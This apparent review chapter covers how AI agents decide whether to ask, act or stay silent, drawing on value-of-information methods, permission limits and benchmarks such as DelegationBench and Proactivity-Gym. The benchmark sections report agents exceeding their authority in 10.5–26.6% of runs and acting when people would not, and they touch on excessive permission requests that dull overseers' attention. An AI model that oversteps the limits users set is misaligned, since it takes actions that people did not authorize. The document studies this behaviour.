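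Horvitz's two dialog utilities therefore combine the value of the answer and the burden of the question into fixed numbers. That is enough for one question with two possible replies and a truthful user. If the user might answer wrongly, or the program could ask something else, a designer would have to set new numbers by hand, whereas they can be recalculated with the general formula.

### An agent that prices its own questions

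*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models do this calculation during a task. The model estimates the probability of each goal the user might have. It then proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how a user with each goal would reply. For every possible reply, the program adds the question and reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and works out the best action. The program then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question is worth asking.

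They tried this on four tasks.

| Task | What the agent must work out | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Animal guessing | Which of 100 animals the other player has in mind | 1 if right |
| Medical diagnosis | Which of 15 conditions a patient has, using real doctor–patient conversations | 10 if right |
| Flight recommendation | Which of three flights a user will prefer, given five earlier choices | Depends on the user's preferences |
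| Online shopping | What to buy when the request leaves out details such as size | 0 to 1, as rated by GPT-4o |

Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four simpler ones. One never asked questions, one asked a fixed number, and one decided when it knew enough. The last kept asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each task and cost. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since superseded.

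With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 on the two guessing tasks combined, compared with 11.49 for the best tuned confidence threshold. The published accuracies and question counts reproduce these scores if the total covers ten animal games and one diagnosis. On that scale, a player who guessed everything correctly without asking any questions would score 20.

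The advantage comes from treating the two tasks differently, which a single confidence threshold can't do because it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. In one example, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that a patient had irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. The agent with a 0.90 threshold stopped there. The value-of-information agent put the value of further questioning at 0.70, continued to question 13, and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with only 55% confidence in "alpaca", which was right, while the threshold agent continued to question 17.

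The results are less impressive beside the other baselines. An agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the patient scored 14.40, slightly better than the value-of-information agent's 14.14. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored about 9.1, against 8.3 for the best fixed number of questions. The highest confidence threshold in the published comparison, 0.90, gave the best result of those tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

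Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, apparently counting small losses, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as matches. The clear losses came with Gemini when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.20, the agent scored −0.96, although asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent that calculated accurately would not, on average, do worse than one that asked nothing, because it could always choose to act at once. Gemini had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

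The paper also calls the method parameter-free, which is true only in that it needs no confidence threshold. Someone still has to decide that a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, and that each question carries a penalty of 0.01. These are the same kind of numbers as LookOut's utilities, and the method cannot determine them. Like LookOut's, the penalty also stays the same from the first question to the fifteenth.

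In these tests the task ended as soon as the agent acted. But real users often reply "No, I meant Friday," so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that compares asking now with acting now and perhaps being corrected. The value of acting is then the reward if the action is right, plus the expected reward from trying again after a correction, minus the effort of making that correction. In a test of household planning, this agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct mistakes, the agent calculated that a question often added nothing.

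The draft appointment already let users correct LookOut's guesses without first being asked, for example by changing Thursday to Friday. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not by itself make them better at judging when to ask.

### What simulated users leave out

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models as the users in their experiments, and Dong and colleagues' experiments also involved no people. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how real people differ from simulated users. In 79 sessions, 19 participants played an operator who wants an agent to make a plan, such as a morning's door-to-door rides, and who knows facts missing from the records. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact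 that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies.

The agent's formula includes a prediction of how the user will reply, so this difference changes what a question is worth. At a probability of 0.6, an answer to LookOut's question was worth 0.28. If 43% of replies gave the program no information, the question would be worth 0.16, less than the 0.22 in utility lost by asking, and LookOut should act without asking. The participants' omissions came after rejected plans and not in reply to direct questions, so the real drop in the question's value may be smaller.

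Simulation sometimes made the task look harder. On 22 tasks, the same agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of cases with the simulated user and 32.9% with people. After the agent had seen its earlier plans rejected, its final plan was unworkable in 6.1% of cases with the simulated user and 7.6% with people.

Tang, Fan and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates the participants' habits, and used it to test four leading models on 43 planning tasks. They calculated exactly which hidden facts would change the best plan. In one task, the best plan depends on vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00 but not on vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40, so a good agent should ask about vehicle 1. The models discovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they were hardly choosing their questions by value. On a scale where 0 is the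 best possible plan and 1 is an unworkable one, the best model's first plan scored 0.03 when the model knew every fact and 0.60 when it had to ask.

The test is harsher than most conversations because the operator refuses to answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?" Tang, Fan and colleagues added this rule so that an agent couldn't get every fact at once. A real dispatcher would probably answer at least in part.

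The planning tasks also reveal a weakness in the calculation, which is that Dong and colleagues' agent looks only one question ahead. One task has a 25-minute limit on each ride. Learning this limit alone would not change the best plan, but learning it along with the other hidden facts would. At the start, the agent would therefore value a question about ride limits at zero, and it might act before finding out that the limit matters.

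### Permission as a limit on the calculation

Every calculation so far allows a large enough benefit to justify any action. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey that sets out a general framework for such systems, reject this. Each action in their framework has a mode (stay silent, ask, assist or act), a content, such as a particular question or draft, and a way of delivering it. "Assist" means offering something that the user can refuse, so LookOut's unsaved draft counts as assisting. The utility of an action is

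task benefit + long-term benefit − interruption − burden of questions − harm from wrong actions − loss of privacy

with a weight on every term but the first. They treat silence as a chance to watch and step in later, so its value includes the value of waiting. Horvitz's rule is a special case, in which the program makes one decision about one possible need and its options form straight lines on a graph.

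The agent checks permission separately instead of including it as a term in the utility calculation. It keeps a record of what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of the user, such as giving or withdrawing consent, can change that record. Before comparing utilities, the agent removes every action that the record doesn't permit and any action whose chance of causing severe harm is above a set level. The permission check never removes silence. The agent then chooses the best of the remaining options. If it doesn't know whether it has permission to act, it may ask but may not act.

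Suppose an assistant may read the user's mail and draft appointments but may not send anything. Bob writes that he needs an answer within ten minutes, and the assistant estimates that accepting for the user is worth 12. If the designer treated the missing permission as a penalty of 10, the assistant would send the reply. Under a hard limit, it could at most draft the reply and ask.

The main argument for the hard limit is that the user set it, whereas the 12 is the assistant's guess about what the user wants. If a high enough guess can override the limit, the limit restrains the assistant only when the assistant already agrees with it. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 would make violations rarer, but the remaining ones would tend to be the cases where the assistant had overestimated the benefit most. Ferreira (2026) makes the same separation in a theoretical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes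 Agency*, arguing that an agent's authority comes from a mandate the user can revoke, and that an agent acting outside it has overstepped even if the action was competent. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, add that an agent should not gain autonomy by giving up respect for the user's limits.

The best reply is that users never write down everything they would allow. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that may be welcome to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. Few people would think to record either rule. If the user is unreachable, as Friday's users often were, a hard limit could stop an agent from doing something almost anyone would have approved, and the harm could be serious. It is also often unclear whether an instruction covers an action. An agent that treats every unclear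 case as forbidden will keep asking for permission, and Anthropic's testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command after seeing many such requests.

Users can address part of this by giving broader permission in advance, for example by allowing an agent to cancel any booking under $200 if they haven't replied within an hour. The choice then stays with the user, but only in situations the user foresaw. In other situations, someone still has to estimate what the user would have allowed, and a hard limit only ensures that doubtful cases are treated as refusals.

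### How agents decide when permission is unclear

Pochampally (2026) tested ten models on such doubtful cases in *DelegationBench*. Each of the 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," and the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash. A second scenario is identical except that the action deletes the thumbnail permanently. The benchmark has 48 such pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see it.

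Three computer science students labeled every scenario, and each model judged every scenario five times. Pochampally measured how often each model agreed with the students' majority label and how often its answers changed in the expected direction within a pair. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Agreed with the students | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
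|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Agreement with the students was a poor measure. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for words that sound risky or suggest missing information, and it agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the models. But the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' answers changed in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most, did not change its behavior in any of the 12 pairs that differed in what was at stake.

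The pairs are a rough test of whether a model follows Horvitz's rule. Permanent deletion makes an unwanted action worse, so the model should need more certainty before acting. All ten models acted less often when an action was irreversible, with drops ranging from 17 to 63 percentage points. The comparison is imprecise because more than half of the pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

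The pairs about permission bear on the dispute over hard limits. In one pair, the calendar edit is the same, but the user has either told the agent to move a meeting to 3 p.m. or only asked it to check the next day's schedule for clashes. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action, almost as if they were applying a hard limit. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and a majority of students still favored acting in 8 of the 12 cases.

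This result gives critics of hard limits some support, although it comes from three students who were judging other people's calendars and had no stake in the outcome. In the trust study by Oh and colleagues, people reacted badly when an agent skipped an approval that the user had explicitly required. Both results make sense if people treat a stated rule as binding and use their judgment when there is no stated rule.

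Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear, because the second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Even so, a developer can't assume that an agent will ask as often when carrying out a task as it does when judging a proposed action.

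The models did much better with written rules. Three of them followed explicit policies with 97–100% accuracy, and their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. So these models can generally apply a limit that a user has stated clearly, but they have more trouble recognizing that an action needs permission when no rule mentions it. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a separate test based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first.

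DelegationBench covers single decisions. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to test agents over a simulated week or more, with a running clock and a simulated user who reacts to what the agent does. It has ten scenarios, from research to shopping, each with three users who differ in how much they want the agent to do. The agent can prepare material without notifying the user, suggest an action for the user to review, or take the action. The researchers tested 23 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times for each scenario and user.

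Each agent was scored on how useful its work was, how well it put urgent work first and postponed the rest, and how often it went as far as the user wanted and no further. Claude Opus 5 had the highest usefulness score, 65.1 out of 100, but it got the timing right only 51.7% of the time and the degree of involvement 52.4% of the time. The other models scored below 20% on timing and between 39% and 51% on involvement. Picking one of the three degrees of involvement at random would be right about a third of the time. The main tests ran without extended reasoning. Increasing it for GPT-5.6 Sol raised the usefulness score from 50.0 to 58.9 without a matching gain on trust.

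The same paper contains evidence that language models are poor judges of users' trust in an agent. Two models rated how much the simulated users would trust each agent, and their ratings mostly followed the quality of the agent's work, with a correlation of 0.70. They rated Claude Opus 5 highly even though it misjudged the user's wishes nearly half the time. The 30 people in the trust study were much less forgiving of such misjudgments.

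Those 30 people also had strong views on timing. Only 26.7% of their choices favored correct help that competed with work in progress, whereas 97.8% favored help that the agent prepared overnight, even if it needed correcting in the morning. When immediate help took only ten minutes to review and didn't interfere with anything, 64.4% of choices still favored getting it later. Horvitz's three options do not include doing the work now and telling the user about it the next day.

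### From a good estimate to the right choice

An agent can have an accurate estimate and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate two reasons why a choice can fall short of the best possible one:

total loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The gap is the utility the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its own estimate. The second term is the utility it loses because the estimate is uncertain. In the LookOut example, at a probability of 0.6, perfect knowledge would give a utility of 1, asking gives 0.78 and acting gives 0.72. A program that acts therefore loses 0.28. Of this, 0.06 is the gap, which it could have avoided by asking, and 0.22 comes from not knowing what the user wants.

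Okcu and colleagues measured both terms in a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained separate programs to read the model's estimate of its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap between its choices and its estimates was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, which is still substantial. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved into it.

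This evidence is narrow because the model is small and the grid has no user to ask. The inferred values also predicted only 45% of the model's moves on new data, with four directions to choose from, so some of the apparent gap may be measurement error. The wall cases don't depend on these inferred values, and they show that a model can have the right information and not use it.

LookOut could not fail in this way because ordinary code compared the probability with the threshold. Dong and colleagues keep some of that protection by using an explicit rule to choose between asking and acting, based on the model's estimates. This approach makes sense whenever a designer can list the options, but the result then depends entirely on the model's probabilities.

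### How far to trust a model's confidence

The 2026 evidence on the accuracy of those probabilities is mixed, and much of it is unfavorable. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in irrelevant material.

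An agent that is overconfident by 16 points may act when it should ask. Suppose a wrong booking loses 1 unit of utility, and asking a question that would reveal the mistake loses 0.05. An agent that is 98% confident expects the question to save 0.02, so it books without asking. If it is actually right 82% of the time, the question would save 0.18 on average, so it should ask.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap between confidence and success on harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Open conjectures are very different from lunch appointments, and letting the model pick the problems widened the gap, because it was more likely to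 pick those it overrated. But an assistant that acts without asking only when its confidence is high selects its cases in the same way, so the actions it takes alone will include a disproportionate number of its overestimates.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them were better calibrated than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so a developer can't infer good calibration from a high score or a recent release date.

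If an agent is consistently right 82% of the time when it states 98% confidence, a developer can easily correct the error with a fitted curve, as Platt did for the scores of the type of classifier LookOut uses. Fitting the curve requires records from the same kind of task. For a scheduling agent, those would be its stated probabilities and whether the user kept each appointment. None of these tests measured a model's confidence about what a person wants, so a developer would have to collect the records from real use.

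A curve can't help if the confidence contains no information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right, and in some cases they were less likely to be. Confidence differed reliably between models, so a stated 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. If an agent's confidence in its guesses about its user were equally uninformative, a threshold on that confidence would sort the user's messages almost at random, however carefully someone had chosen the utilities.
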